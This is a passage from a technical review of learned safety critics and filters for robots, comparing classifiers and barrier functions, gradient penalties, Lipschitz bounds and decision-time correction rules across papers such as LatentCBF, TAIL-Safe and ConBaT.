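Both critics classify all four actions correctly. The first gives full braking and coasting the same score, although the cart can coast for only two more steps and a third would doom it. Nakamura and colleagues show the same effect in their simulated car. All the sampled actions had similarly high scores when the margin was a classifier, but about half scored visibly lower when the margin was smooth. They computed these values on a grid instead of learning them, so better training of the value network would not have fixed the problem.

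TAIL-Safe's classifier may also have had flat gradients because it barely used the action. The base policy is deterministic, so each recorded state comes with only one action, apart from added noise. A network can then predict the outcome from the 149 numbers that describe the state without using the 8 that describe the action. One sign of this is that TAIL-Safe's own critic, which predicts a target value instead of a class, had an average gradient of only 0.036 before Ahmed and Begum added their remedies.

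An accurate failure classifier also does not guarantee a good filter. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) built classifiers and filters on several vision networks and fine-tuned them for each purpose. In one simulated task, a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl. The network whose classifier best matched the true labels, with a correlation of 0.62, produced a filter that allowed 5.3 violations per run, compared with 5.0 without a filter. The network with the worst match, 0.45, produced the best filter, which allowed 0.4 violations. These filters switch to a backup policy and do not follow the critic's slope at decision time, so the mismatch between classifier accuracy and filter performance probably arises because the safety value and backup policy are harder to learn with some image representations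 than with others.

### Training the raw output to behave like a distance

The simplest remedy for a saturated classifier is to use the raw output x instead of the probability p. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999 are almost equal, but they correspond to x values of 6.9 and 11.5. The collision checker in *NeuralSVCD for Efficient Swept Volume Collision Detection* (2025) uses x as a stand-in for the distance to a collision. Because the checker is trained only to classify, x can differ from the true distance, and a trajectory optimizer sometimes gets stuck in a local minimum, where no small change improves the score. In the paper's tests, sampling many trajectories before the optimizer starts following the slope largely solved this problem.

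Ruan, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Prof. Robot*, instead train x to change at a steady rate. Their network classifies the poses of a robot arm as colliding or free, and they add the penalty

(‖∇x‖ − 1)²,

where ‖∇x‖ is the length of the gradient with respect to the joint angles. The penalty is zero when x changes by one unit per unit of angle, as a distance would. A learned factor multiplies x before the sigmoid, so the classification can still be sharp. Without that factor, accuracy dropped from 97.7% to 85.4%.

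The penalty slightly reduced accuracy, from 98.4% to 97.7%. But without it, the gradients were so small that the optimizer struggled to move colliding poses to free ones even after 1,000 iterations. With it, Ruan and colleagues moved 1,000 colliding poses almost entirely out of contact in an average of 24 iterations. Their problem is easier than training a safety critic, since a collision depends only on the present pose and a simulator can label as many poses as needed.

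### A gradient penalty between safe and failed states

LatentCBF applies a similar penalty to its margin function, written ℓ, which takes the compressed state of a world model. Training picks a recorded safe state z⁺, a recorded failed state z⁻ and a random number u between 0 and 1, and forms a point on the straight line between the two states:

ẑ = u · z⁻ + (1 − u) · z⁺.

The loss then has three terms:

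λ₁ · (average ℓ of failed states − average ℓ of safe states) + λ₂ · average of (‖∇ℓ(ẑ)‖ − β)² + λ₃ · classification loss.

The first term pushes the scores of safe and failed states apart, and the second keeps the slope between them near a target β. Both come from Wasserstein GANs, a family of generative models. Adding a constant to every score would change neither term, so the classification loss is needed to put zero at the edge of the failure set.

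For the simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues set β to 0.1 and λ₂ to 10. The penalty is then 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 for a slope of 1 but only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for a slope of 0, so it mainly discourages steep jumps. When the penalty is large enough to prevent a jump, the score has to change gradually over the whole distance between failed and safe states, which produces the useful slope.

With the penalty, the largest change in the margin within one step, averaged over 100 runs of the unfiltered policy, fell from 1.2 to 0.17. The F1 score, which combines the share of states labeled safe that are safe with the share of safe states that are labeled safe, rose from 0.981 to 0.991.

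The drop in the jump from 1.2 to 0.17 may not mean that the slope is more informative. Dividing every score by seven would have the same effect, and the team's sensitivity tests show that a heavier gradient penalty generally shrinks the scores overall. Dividing the jump by the range of the scores would give a fairer measure. The F1 score doesn't show that the type of error changed. False alarms fell from 2.5% to 0.6% of all states, but failed states that the margin function called safe, which are the worse error for a safety filter, rose from 0.63% to 1.0%.

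The robot trials are better evidence because they count finished tasks. When the margin was trained without the gradient penalty, the same type of filter lifted the bag safely in 38% of 60 runs, compared with 80% for LatentCBF. Neither version spilled anything, so they differed only in how often the robot stalled. From the starting position where the base policy always spilled, the version without the penalty stalled in all 20 runs, while the version with it succeeded in all 20. Chance cannot explain that gap. However, the version without the penalty also lacked the term that pushes the scores apart, so the comparison tests the new loss as a whole. Tabbara and colleagues use a similar gradient penalty for their failure classifiers but do not report results without it.

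### What the Lipschitz theorem covers

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of distance between inputs. Nakamura and colleagues prove a limit on the safety value's constant, L_V, in terms of the margin's constant, L_ℓ. The result also depends on L_f, the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states when the same action is taken in both.

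The proof compares the values of two nearby states under the discounted reachability equation. If the present margins decide both values, the values differ by at most L_ℓ times the distance between the states. If the future decides them, the difference comes partly from the present margins, with weight 1 − γ, and partly from the next states, which can be L_f times as far apart. This gives

L_V ≤ (1 − γ) · L_ℓ + γ · L_f · L_V.

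Solving for L_V and combining the two cases gives the theorem:

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ · L_f)}, provided that γ · L_f < 1.

If L_f is 1 or less, the safety value is never steeper than the margin. At LatentCBF's γ of 0.995, the limit on the safety value's steepness rises quickly as L_f grows past 1, from 4.9 times the margin's Lipschitz constant at L_f = 1.004 to 200 times at L_f = 1.005. The theorem no longer applies above about 1.00503.

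Even simple machines exceed this. Two carts that start at the same place with different speeds move apart, and the cart's L_f is about 1.051 in metres and metres per second. The simulated car on which the team tested LatentCBF has about the same L_f, in its own units of distance and in radians, because it moves 0.1 units per step in the direction it faces. Other units can lower the constant, but nobody chooses the units of a world model's compressed state. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may fail there, and that contact between objects can make the limit very loose.

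The theorem puts an upper limit on the value's slope, so under its assumptions a smooth margin is enough to keep the value from being steep. The paper also concludes from the theorem that a smooth barrier function requires a smooth margin. This does not follow, because a jump in the present margin leaves the undiscounted value unchanged if the worst point lies further ahead. Nor does the theorem rule out a flat value, since a constant function satisfies any upper limit on slope. The cart's table and the robot trials are better reasons to smooth the margin.

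### Limiting the slope layer by layer

TAIL-Safe limits its critic's slope through spectral normalization. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W, and the largest singular value of W, written σ(W), is the most that this multiplication can stretch any vector. Replacing W with

W / σ(W)

gives a layer that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. If the activation functions between the layers have slopes of at most 1, the slope of the whole network cannot exceed the product of the layers' limits.

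Ahmed and Begum give their four-layer critic a slope limit of 2.5. Over 10,000 random samples, they measured a maximum slope of 2.31 and an average of 0.87, which supports the limit but doesn't prove it. Normalizing each layer to 1 should limit the whole network's slope to 1, so the network probably contains further scaling that the paper does not describe.

Limiting the critic's steepness makes corrections more stable, because if the gradient changes sharply between neighbouring actions, each correction may undo the previous one. The team saw this oscillation with limits above 3, while limits below 2 kept the critic from fitting its targets. Spectral normalization, which limits steepness, does not by itself prevent flat gradients, since the classifier also used it and 97.4% of its gradients were flat.

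The paper also claims that a correction of length r raises the score by at least

r · (g − L · r/2),

where g is the length of the gradient and L is the limit on the critic's slope. The proof actually needs a limit on how quickly the gradient changes. Take the score −|a|, whose slope never exceeds 1. At a = −0.01 the gradient points towards zero, but a step of 0.05 overshoots the peak and lowers the score from −0.01 to −0.04. TAIL-Safe's smooth activation functions exclude sharp peaks like this one, so a suitable limit exists, but it need not be 2.5.

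Even with L = 2.5, the formula guarantees an improvement from a step of 0.05 only when the gradient is longer than 0.0625. With spectral normalization alone, TAIL-Safe's critic had an average gradient length of 0.041, below that threshold.

### A hill around successful actions

Ahmed and Begum therefore add a loss that shapes the score into a hill. At a state s from a successful run, let a* be the action taken there. Training samples a nearby action a by adding up to 0.1 in either direction to each component of a*, and the loss is

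max(0, Q(s, a) − (1 − c · ‖a − a*‖)),

where c sets how steeply the hill falls. (The paper writes α for c.) The loss is a ceiling on the score, with a height of 1 at a* and less further away. With c = 2, the ceiling at a distance of 0.1 is 0.8, so a score of 0.9 there costs 0.1 and a score of 0.7 costs nothing. The main loss keeps the peak up by drawing the score at a* towards its target.

The ceiling creates a slope only if it is lower than some of the scores the critic would otherwise give. In the paper's plots, the score at the successful action is only about 0.3. With c = 2, the ceiling never drops below 0.43 within the sampled range, so a critic that gave every nearby action 0.3 would incur no penalty. Anyone who reimplements this loss would need to choose c based on the actual height of the peaks.

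The ablation started from 200 unsafe states and added the two remedies in turn.

| Critic | Successful corrections (%) | Average gradient | Average steps to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 20 | 0.036 | 170 |
| Spectral normalization | 35 | 0.041 | 67 |
| Spectral normalization and hill loss | 100 | 0.802 | 2 |

The hill loss made the largest difference. The test allowed up to 200 steps of length 0.2, whereas the filter on the robot stops after 10 steps of length 0.05, a total distance of 0.5. The version with spectral normalization alone needed 67 of the longer steps on average, a total distance of 13.4, so it would rarely finish within the robot's limit. Even the full critic can make only small corrections on the robot. With a slope of about 0.8, ten steps raise the score by roughly 0.4, so an action that scores −0.6 would usually remain unsafe.

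The hill also makes the correction partly a form of imitation. The ceiling falls away from a* equally in every direction, so its slope points straight at a*, and a correction moves the proposed action towards one that worked in a similar state. This can help, since that action did lead to success, but the score no longer ranks actions by safety alone. Suppose that drivers in successful runs brake at 1.6 m/s² when the cart is 5 metres from the wall at 4 m/s. The hill would peak at that braking rate and give full braking a lower score, although full braking leaves more room to stop.

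A simple control would replace the critic's gradient with a direct pull towards the nearest successful action. If that worked equally well, the critic would only help determine when to intervene, and imitation would supply the direction. Ahmed and Begum's ablation does not include this control. They apply the hill loss only at states from successful runs, to avoid creating false safe regions, so at other states, where corrections may matter most, the slope depends on how well the network generalizes. They do report that, without the shaping, 12% of unsafe states had plateaus on which a correction would stall.

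### A barrier function against a classifier

*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) compares the two kinds of score in a planner for a simulated robot arm. The planner, which has no imitation policy, compresses the arm's joint angles and hand position into seven numbers, then changes these step by step to bring the hand to a target. The classifier and the barrier network both have four hidden layers of 2,048 units, but the barrier network has no final sigmoid. Its training combines hinge losses with a decay loss, much as ConBaT's does. A plan counted as a success if the hand ended within 10 millimetres of the target and a separate geometric check found no collision.

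With one fixed obstacle, the barrier planner succeeded in 75.6% of 500 scenarios, while the best of 35 classifier settings reached 63.6%. This 12-point difference is not due to chance. The barrier's figure is also the best from 21 decay rates, but all five rates from 0.05 to 0.25 gave at least 74%, so a lucky setting doesn't explain the difference either.

It is unclear whether the barrier's slope caused the improvement. The planner weighed the classifier's score as a penalty against reaching the target, but used the barrier in a separate correction after each step, so the comparison changed both the score and how the planner used it. Ravula and Ramesh attribute much of the gain to better gradients but did not measure them. A hinge loss does not guarantee such gradients, because a network that jumps from −1 to 1 at the boundary and is flat elsewhere already has zero loss.

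The shared settings may also have favoured the barrier. Both planners used a learning rate of 0.03, which the team chose because the barrier's correction is only accurate for small steps. The 35 classifier settings varied two weights in the planner's objective but not the learning rate. With its original settings, including a learning rate of 0.15, the classifier planner succeeded in 70.5% of scenarios with random obstacles, where the barrier planner did far worse. Applying the barrier's correction rule to the classifier's raw output would show how much of the 12-point gain comes from the score itself.

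## Changing the action at decision time

When the critic rejects a proposed action, the filter must find another within a few milliseconds. It needs one rule for when to intervene and another for what to execute instead. Both rules affect whether the robot stays safe and finishes its task.

### One decision on the cart

Take the earlier example again, with the cart 5 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, the uncorrected barrier function h = d − v²/4 = 1 and a decay rate of 0.1. The base policy proposes to coast (a = 0). After an acceleration a, the next value of h is

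h(next) = 4.6 − (4 + 0.1a)²/4 = 0.6 − 0.2a − 0.0025a².

Coasting falls 0.3 short of the required 0.9, and the smallest change that meets the condition is to set a = −1.53. The rules in this section give quite different answers.

| Rule | Executed acceleration (m/s²) | Next h |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.600 |
| Smallest change that meets the condition | −1.53 | 0.900 |
| One first-order step | −1.50 | 0.894 |
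| The same step with its multiplier clipped to 1 | −0.20 | 0.640 |
| Nearest accepted of 25 evenly spaced actions | −1.67 | 0.926 |
| Switch to full braking | −2.00 | 0.990 |
| Change the action only if the next h is negative | 0 | 0.600 |

The rule in the last row lets the cart coast for two more steps, until h is 0.2 and another step of coasting would make it −0.2. Braking at 1.01 m/s² then brings the next h to zero. From there, h falls by a centimetre per step even under full braking, and the cart hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. The corrected function, which subtracts a further v/20, prevents this collision, but the filter still lets the cart coast for two steps, after which the cart must brake at the full 2 m/s² until it stops at the wall.

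A filter that had applied the decay condition from the start would have acted much sooner. A cart coasting at 4 m/s meets the condition until it is 8 metres from the wall. At 7.6 metres, the filter would start to brake at just 0.2 m/s². This early, gentle braking is the main advantage of the decay condition over testing only the sign, but the filter changes many more actions, and the critic's scores have to be accurate far from danger as well as close to it.

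### The quadratic program

For many machines, the rate at which the state changes is linear in the action. The cart is one of them, since in continuous time its distance changes at the rate −v and its speed at the rate a. The barrier condition then becomes a linear inequality in the action:

−v − (v/2) · a ≥ −α · h.

The filter chooses the action that minimizes the squared distance to the proposed one, subject to this inequality and the motors' limits. This is a quadratic program, which has a single best solution that standard solvers find quickly and reliably. It can handle several barrier functions at once, with one inequality for each.

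A continuous decay rate of 1 per second corresponds to about 10% per 0.1-second step. For the cart, the inequality is then −4 − 2a ≥ −1, so the nearest allowed action is a = −1.5. The inequality applies only to the present instant, but the action stays constant for the whole step, so the next h is 0.894 instead of 0.9.

Nakamura and colleagues point out that the discrete-time condition does not generally give a quadratic program. The cart's next speed is linear in a, but h squares that speed, so the constraint contains a². A neural network can make the constraint far more irregular and leave several separate regions of acceptable actions. The quadratic program also requires the equations of motion, which are not available for a bag of sweets. Filters with learned critics therefore use approximations.

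### A first-order correction

Ravula and Ramesh approximate the barrier function by a straight line at the proposed step and solve for the correction directly. Their planner chooses the arm's next position z in a compressed space, so z is both the action and the next state. At each step it proceeds as follows:

1. Take a step towards the goal, ignoring obstacles, and compute the barrier value B(z) there.
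2. Set the floor to (1 − α) times the present barrier value, and accept z if B(z) is at least this high.
3. Otherwise compute the gradient g of B at z and the multiplier κ = (floor − B(z)) / ‖g‖², with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero.
4. Clip κ to at most 1 and move to z + κg.

For a robot that chooses actions, g would be the gradient with respect to the action. In the cart example, g is −0.2, so κ is 0.3/0.04 = 7.5 and the correction is 7.5 × (−0.2) = −1.5. The result misses the floor by 0.006 because the true curve bends slightly. Repeating the calculation from the corrected action brings the total correction to −1.529 and reduces the miss to about two millionths, so a second gradient evaluation is worthwhile when time allows.

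Clipping κ to at most 1 is a poor way to limit the size of the correction, because the correction then cannot be longer than the gradient. Places with a gentle slope need the longest corrections but get the shortest ones. The effect of clipping also depends on the scale of the scores. If the cart's h were multiplied by 7.5, κ would be exactly 1 and the correction would again be −1.5. Limiting how far the action may move, in the action's own units, would avoid both problems.

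The table shows how the planner did with some of the 21 decay rates that the team tried on the task with one fixed obstacle:

| Decay rate | Success (%) | Reached goal (%) | Free of collisions (%) | Steps corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.8 | 56.4 | 88.2 | 90.8 |
| 0.05 | 74.4 | 86.2 | 87.0 | 67.0 |
| 0.10 | 74.4 | 88.2 | 85.0 | 52.3 |
| 0.20 | 75.6 | 91.4 | 82.0 | 37.9 |
| 0.30 | 71.0 | 92.2 | 75.8 | 31.7 |
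| 1.00 | 58.0 | 99.0 | 58.4 | 19.7 |

At a decay rate of 0, the barrier value is not allowed to fall, and the planner often gets stuck. At 1, the barrier value only has to stay non-negative, and nearly all plans reach the goal but 41.6% collide. Ravula and Ramesh name 0.20 as the best setting, but the success rate hardly differs between decay rates of 0.05 and 0.25, while the share of plans with a collision rises from 13.0% to 20.8%. Stuck plans and collisions lower the success rate equally, so a decay rate near 0.05 is better for anyone who considers collisions worse.

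Even a decay rate of 1 would prevent every collision if the barrier function and the correction were exact. The collisions therefore come from errors in the barrier network, the correction, and the decoder that turns compressed positions into joint angles. A low decay rate partly makes up for these errors by keeping the arm farther from the boundary.

The results were similar with four possible obstacle positions, where success peaked at 83.8% with a decay rate of 0.10. With fully random obstacles, success peaked at only 33.0%, with a decay rate of 0.05. The barrier value before correction averaged −0.28 in those tests, and a decay rate of 0.05 requires the planner to make up only a twentieth of the deficit per step. Setting the floor to zero whenever the current value is negative would require it to make up the whole deficit in one step, but the larger correction would rely more heavily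 on the straight-line approximation.

### Gradient steps on a penalty

ConBaT corrects the action by gradient descent on a penalty:

1. Score the proposed action a with the future critic C_f, and execute it if the score is at least the threshold η.
2. Otherwise start from a change Δa of zero and take one to three gradient steps that reduce max(η − C_f(s, a + Δa), 0).
3. Execute a + Δa.

This rule needs a critic with a usable slope, but no equations of motion or backup policy. It is also fairly fast. In the office tests, the runs took 852 seconds with the filter and 667 without it. A conventional planner that solved an optimization problem over nearby obstacles at every step took 35,580 seconds.

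ConBaT applies the decay condition only in training. At decision time it compares the score with a fixed threshold η, so the score can drop steeply in one step as long as it stays above η.

Meng and colleagues also give a version of the penalty that includes the size of the change:

λ · ‖Δa‖ + max(−C_f(s, a + Δa), 0).

The weight λ has to be smaller than the critic's slope. Suppose the cart's next h is −0.2 and each unit of braking raises it by about 0.2. With λ = 0.1, a unit of braking adds 0.1 to the first term and removes 0.2 from the second, so the best choice is to brake until h reaches zero. With λ = 0.3, a unit of braking adds 0.3 and removes only 0.2, so the best choice is to leave the dangerous action unchanged. The appendix omits the first term, so the change to the action stays small only because the search starts at zero change and takes few steps.

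The threshold had a large effect on the racing track. The team ran each setting 128 times.

| Threshold | Collision rate (%) | Crashes | Average run length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 87.5 | 112 | 344 |
| −0.05 | 36.7 | 47 | 714 |
| 0 | 4.7 | 6 | 958 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 2 | 983 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 991 |

With a threshold of −0.1, the filter was nearly useless. This is consistent with ConBaT's losses, which encourage the critic's score to fall towards zero before a crash, but not necessarily below it. Raising the threshold from −0.1 to 0 prevented 106 crashes. Raising it to 0.2 prevented five more, a difference that would arise by chance in about one comparison in eight. The test could not measure the drawbacks of a high threshold, because the car only had to keep driving and excess caution could not hurt its result.

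The car crashed once in 128 runs with each of one, two, three and four gradient steps, so the number of steps made no difference. The learning rate, which scales each step, may have mattered slightly. There were no crashes at 0.05, one each at 0.1 and 0.2, two at 0.3 and three at 0.5. Meng and colleagues attribute the increase to unstable optimization, but a difference of three crashes could also be chance.

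Their optimizer, RMSProp, may explain why one step was enough. It divides each gradient by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so the length of a step depends mostly on the learning rate. With the default settings in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, the first step is ten times the learning rate. If the team used those defaults, a single step at a rate of 0.2 could change the steering by 2 radians, the racing car's entire range. Anyone who reimplements the rule should therefore check how far the action moves.

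### Climbing until the score is no longer negative

TAIL-Safe takes steps of fixed length and checks the score after each one:

1. Execute the proposed action if its score Q is zero or higher.
2. Otherwise move the action by 0.05 in the direction of the gradient, a ← a + 0.05 · ∇Q/‖∇Q‖, and clip it to the robot's limits.
3. Repeat until Q is no longer negative, or stop after ten steps.

Dividing by the gradient's length keeps the filter from slowing down where the slope is gentle. The filter stops at the first acceptable action it reaches, so it overshoots by at most one step. However, where the gradient is almost zero, its direction may be mostly noise, and the filter still takes a full step.

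Ahmed and Begum report an average of 2.3 steps per correction but also call three to five typical. The filter intervened less than once per run on average. A check and its correction together took 2.8 milliseconds, well within the 50 available at 20 decisions per second. The right step length depends on the units. If the cart's acceleration changed by only 0.05 m/s² per step, ten steps would give −0.5 m/s² and a next h of 0.70, far short of 0.9.

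Their guarantee of progress per step, discussed earlier, uses the slope limit of 2.5 where it needs M, the most the gradient can change per unit of distance. If g is the gradient's length at the start, the slope in the direction of the step is still at least g − M·t after the action has moved a distance t. Adding this up over a step of length r gives a gain of at least r · (g − M · r/2). A valid M can be estimated from the network's design. Suppose that it has three hidden layers, that spectral normalization limits each weight matrix to a stretch of 1, and that the output is then scaled by 2.5. The slope of its activation function (Softplus with β = 5) changes by at most 1.25 per unit of input. The three layers together then give

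M ≤ 3 × 1.25 × 2.5 ≈ 9.4.

On these assumptions, a step of 0.05 is certain to raise the score wherever the gradient is longer than about 0.23, whereas the threshold in the paper's version is 0.06. The full critic's gradient averages 0.80, and at that length each step is guaranteed to raise the score by about 0.028, instead of the 0.037 that the paper's formula gives. The guarantee can therefore probably be repaired for the critic the team used on the robot, but not for the versions without the hill loss, whose gradients averaged about 0.04.

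Even a correct guarantee for one step does not ensure that the score reaches zero, because the gradient shrinks as the action approaches a peak, and the peak may be below zero. The proof also does not account for clipping. If the best step is to brake harder but the brakes are already fully on, clipping cancels the step.

### Choosing among sampled actions, or switching

LatentCBF tests thousands of candidate actions and takes the acceptable one that is closest to the proposal:

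1. Get the proposed action from the base policy and a backup action from the safety policy.
2. Generate 7,600 candidate actions from these two.
3. Keep each candidate a for which Q(a) − ε ≥ (1 − α) · (Q(backup) − ε).
4. Execute the kept candidate nearest to the proposed action. If there is none, execute the backup action.

The backup action's score estimates the best score available in the current state, and ε is a small margin for learning errors. An advantage of this rule is that every action the filter executes has passed the critic's test, except when the filter falls back on the backup. ConBaT's rule and the first-order correction execute the corrected action without requiring it to pass. Scoring that action once more would reveal the failures and take little computation.

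Nakamura and colleagues place 400 candidates on each of 19 lines. The same 7,600 candidates spread evenly over the arm's six dimensions of movement would give fewer than five values per dimension. Some lines run from the proposed action to the backup action, either in all the movement dimensions or along a single axis, and others run towards no movement. The filter can therefore remove the upward part of a motion and keep the rest. In one test, the robot held the bag by its closed end, and the fixed diagonal lift it was following would have spilled the sweets. The filter let it slide the bag along the table instead. But the filter cannot find a safe action that lies on none of the lines.

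Which action is nearest also depends on how the dimensions are scaled, because a distance in metres and an angle in radians cannot be compared directly. The team normalized each movement dimension by how much it varied in the training data.

The alternative is a switching filter, which executes the proposed action if its score is at least ε and the backup action otherwise. The critic only has to be accurate near the threshold and doesn't need to rank alternatives well. When the filter switches, the action comes from a policy trained to be as safe as possible, rather than being one that only just passes the threshold. But the backup policy doesn't take the task into account, so the robot may stay safe and make no progress.

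The team compared both filters on the real arm, using the same critic. The table gives spills / stalls / successes for 20 trials from each starting position.

| Filter | First start | Second start | Third start | All 60 trials (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 20 | 17 / 0 / 3 | 62 / 0 / 38 |
| Switching | 0 / 18 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 20 | 0 / 19 / 1 | 0 / 62 / 38 |
| Minimal change | 0 / 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 / 20 | 0 / 12 / 8 | 0 / 20 / 80 |

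The switching filter prevented all 37 spills, but the robot then stalled in 37 trials, so the number of successes did not change. Most of the minimal-change filter's gain came from the first start. From the third start, it succeeded eight times, which is clearly better than the switching filter's one success, but the difference from the unfiltered policy's three could be due to chance. Twelve trials from that start still stalled. The team attributes this partly to corrections that moved the arm into situations unlike those the base policy was trained on.

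In the simulated car, both filters raised the share of safe runs from 41% to 100%. When they intervened, the switching filter changed the turn rate by an average of 2.0, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the minimal-change filter changed it by 1.1. Nakamura and colleagues describe the minimal-change filter as 45% smoother, but the average covers only the steps at which a filter intervened. A filter that acts early and often can have a low average and still change the motion more in total. The average also does not measure how much the action changes from one step to the next.

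### Guiding a diffusion or flow policy while it samples

A diffusion or flow policy builds an action in small steps, and engineers can add the critic's gradient to each step. The policy's own updates move the action towards something a demonstrator might have done, while the gradient moves it away from danger.

This kind of guidance can also move a policy from one way of doing a task to another. Suppose a policy chooses a dangerous grasp 85% of the time and a safe one 15%. Guidance is meant to multiply the probability of each choice by e^(−cost) and rescale the results to add up to one. If the dangerous grasp has a cost of 5 and the safe one a cost of 0, the chance of the dangerous grasp falls to 3.7%. A rule that minimizes the change to the action may instead produce a slightly altered version of the dangerous grasp.

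Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Streaming Stochastic Interpolant Policy*, derive the exact correction for a broad family of these policies. At each sampling step, it adds

2ε · ∇ log u(a)

to the direction in which the policy would move the action a. The function u(a) is the average of e^(−future cost) over the ways the base policy might continue from a, and ε sets how much random noise the sampler adds. Without noise the term vanishes, which is why the team uses a random sampler where earlier work on streaming policies used a deterministic one.

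Instead of generating a chunk of actions before the robot moves, a streaming policy executes each sampling step as an action. Its control loop is short:

1. Read the latest positions of the robot and the obstacles.
2. Compute the base policy's direction from the current action.
3. Estimate the gradient of log u and add the correction.
4. Take one step, execute the result as the next action, and repeat.

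A streaming policy can therefore react when an obstacle moves partway through an action sequence. The critic also scores only actions the robot will carry out, whereas in ordinary diffusion it would have to score partly denoised ones.

Jiang and colleagues estimate the gradient in two ways. The first simulates 32 or 64 continuations of three or four steps each and backpropagates through them. It requires no further training but doesn't account for anything beyond those steps. The second uses a critic, trained in advance, that takes the obstacle's position as an input. They compare both with a simple force that pushes the robot away from obstacles, and with guided policies that generate eight actions at a time. In the first three tests, the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place past obstacles. In the last three, a simulated arm lifts a cube, fits a square nut onto a peg or moves a can.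 The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Fixed obstacles | Oscillating obstacle | Chasing obstacle | Lift | Square | Can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, eight actions at a time | 58.5 | 38 | 12 | 71 | 58 | 51 |
| Flow, eight actions at a time | 56.0 | 50 | 8 | 72 | 48 | 51 |
| Streaming, repulsive force | 68.6 | 54 | 30 | 35 | 32 | 14 |
| Streaming, simulated continuations | 66.7 | 56 | 36 | 45 | 50 | 51 |
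| Streaming, learned critic | 74.3 | 68 | 30 | 73 | 79 | 78 |

Streaming helps most when the obstacle chases the robot. The diffusion policy takes about 92 milliseconds per action and computes eight at once, so the robot waits roughly 0.7 seconds for each batch. Streaming with the learned critic takes 15 milliseconds per action. On a real arm with fast-moving obstacles, guided diffusion succeeded in 1 of 20 trials, and streaming with the learned critic succeeded in 13.

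The results support the learned critic more than the theory behind it. The derivation assumes that costs add up over time, but the critic in the table was trained on a collision-risk score that does not, because it is based on the smallest distance to the obstacle and the angle of approach. A critic trained on distance costs that do add up reached 65.7% with fixed obstacles, no better than the simple repulsive force. With about 100 test cases per method, even the gap between 65.7% and 74.3% could be due to chance. The team also tuned the guidance strength for each method to maximize success, so the figures are best cases.

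Guidance makes dangerous actions less likely, but the procedure does not reject those the sampler still produces. A final check by the critic could reject them, with a backup action available. Strong guidance can also prevent the arm from completing its task. In some failed lifts, the push away from the obstacle cancelled the upward motion the arm needed.

### Getting stuck and jittering

A correction that follows the gradient can stop at a local optimum that scores higher than nearby actions but is still unsafe. Suppose a car is heading for a pillar with a narrow gap on its left and an open road on its right. If the base policy steers slightly left, the gradient may point towards the gap, where the score peaks at −0.1, although a sharp right turn would score 0.5. Meng and colleagues list local optima among the limitations of their method. Starting the search from several actions, including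 the backup action, makes it less likely that the correction will get stuck at an unsafe one. Sampling avoids the problem if some candidates fall in the safe region.

If the car is heading straight at the pillar and both sides are equally open, the gradient is close to zero and small errors determine its direction. The filter may steer left at one step and right at the next, so that the car drives into the pillar even though each correction looked reasonable. Choosing the nearest acceptable action has the same weakness when two candidates are almost equally close. Starting each search from the previous correction, or adding a penalty for departing from the last executed action, helps the filter keep steering to the same side. Both changes also make the filter slower to change course when the situation changes.

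Jitter can also arise at the threshold, where a switching filter may hand control to the backup policy, return it to the base policy as soon as the score recovers, and repeat this many times a second. A common remedy is to use two thresholds. For example, the filter might intervene when the score falls below 0.05 but return control only when it rises above 0.15.

Memory in an optimizer causes another form of jitter. Ravula and Ramesh plan with the Adam optimizer, which accumulates momentum from past steps. After a correction, the old momentum would push the arm back towards the obstacle, so they reset Adam's memory each time the correction changes a step.

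### When no action passes

The filter may find no acceptable action for several reasons, each requiring a different response. Failure may actually be unavoidable from the current state, and the best choice is then the least harmful action, such as full braking for the cart.

The condition may also be stricter than necessary. At h = 0.05, full braking lowers h to 0.04, but a decay rate of 0.1 requires h to stay at or above 0.045. A decay rate of 0.2 lowers that limit to 0.04, so full braking meets the condition. Optimal-decay barrier functions make the decay rate a variable in the quadratic program, so the program can loosen it in exchange for a penalty. Another standard method adds a slack variable, which allows violations but penalizes them heavily. Both methods return an action where the strict program would return none, but a system that uses slack should record how often it does so, because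 the safety argument no longer holds at those steps.

Finally, the search may have missed a safe action. TAIL-Safe's published rule does not specify what the robot should do if the score is still negative after ten steps. ConBaT executes whatever action its last gradient step produced. LatentCBF has the clearest rule, which is to execute the backup action, but that action is only as good as the backup policy. Standing still can be a reasonable backup for an arm holding a bag over a table, but not for a walking robot in mid-stride or a car on a motorway.

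## When steering leads outside the training data

A safety critic can steer the robot into states that the training data doesn't cover. The critic may then score a state wrongly, or the search for a better action may return one that the critic overrates. Even a safe correction can leave the base policy in a situation that no demonstration covers, and the robot may then stay safe but never finish its task.

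### States the critic has not seen

Steering can lead to states unfamiliar to the critic even when the robot's surroundings haven't changed. Suppose the recordings show the cart either stopping two metres from the wall or coasting into it at 4 m/s. A filter that slows the cart gradually would bring it to half a metre from the wall at low speed, a state that appears in neither kind of run. The critic has to extrapolate there, even though all its labels were correct. The area that ConBaT's critic wrongly scored as safe was on the same office map its training data came from.

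New surroundings make the problem worse. ConBaT was tested on two racing tracks missing from its training data, and it never crashed on Silverstone but crashed in 61.7% of runs on Austin. The critic still helped on Austin, where runs lasted an average of 678 of 1,000 steps with it, while the base policy alone crashed in every run, after 57 steps on average. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the base policy on the new tracks without a critic, it still crashed in 97% of runs on Silverstone and all runs on Austin.

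The car's observations may explain why results differed so much between the two tracks. The car measures only its distance and angle from the centre line, so a single observation doesn't describe the next bend. At the same distance and angle, the car can be safe before a gentle bend but unable to avoid failure before a sharp one. If Austin's bends are sharper than those in the training data, the critic could fail even on readings like those it was trained on, and a check for unusual observations would not catch the error.

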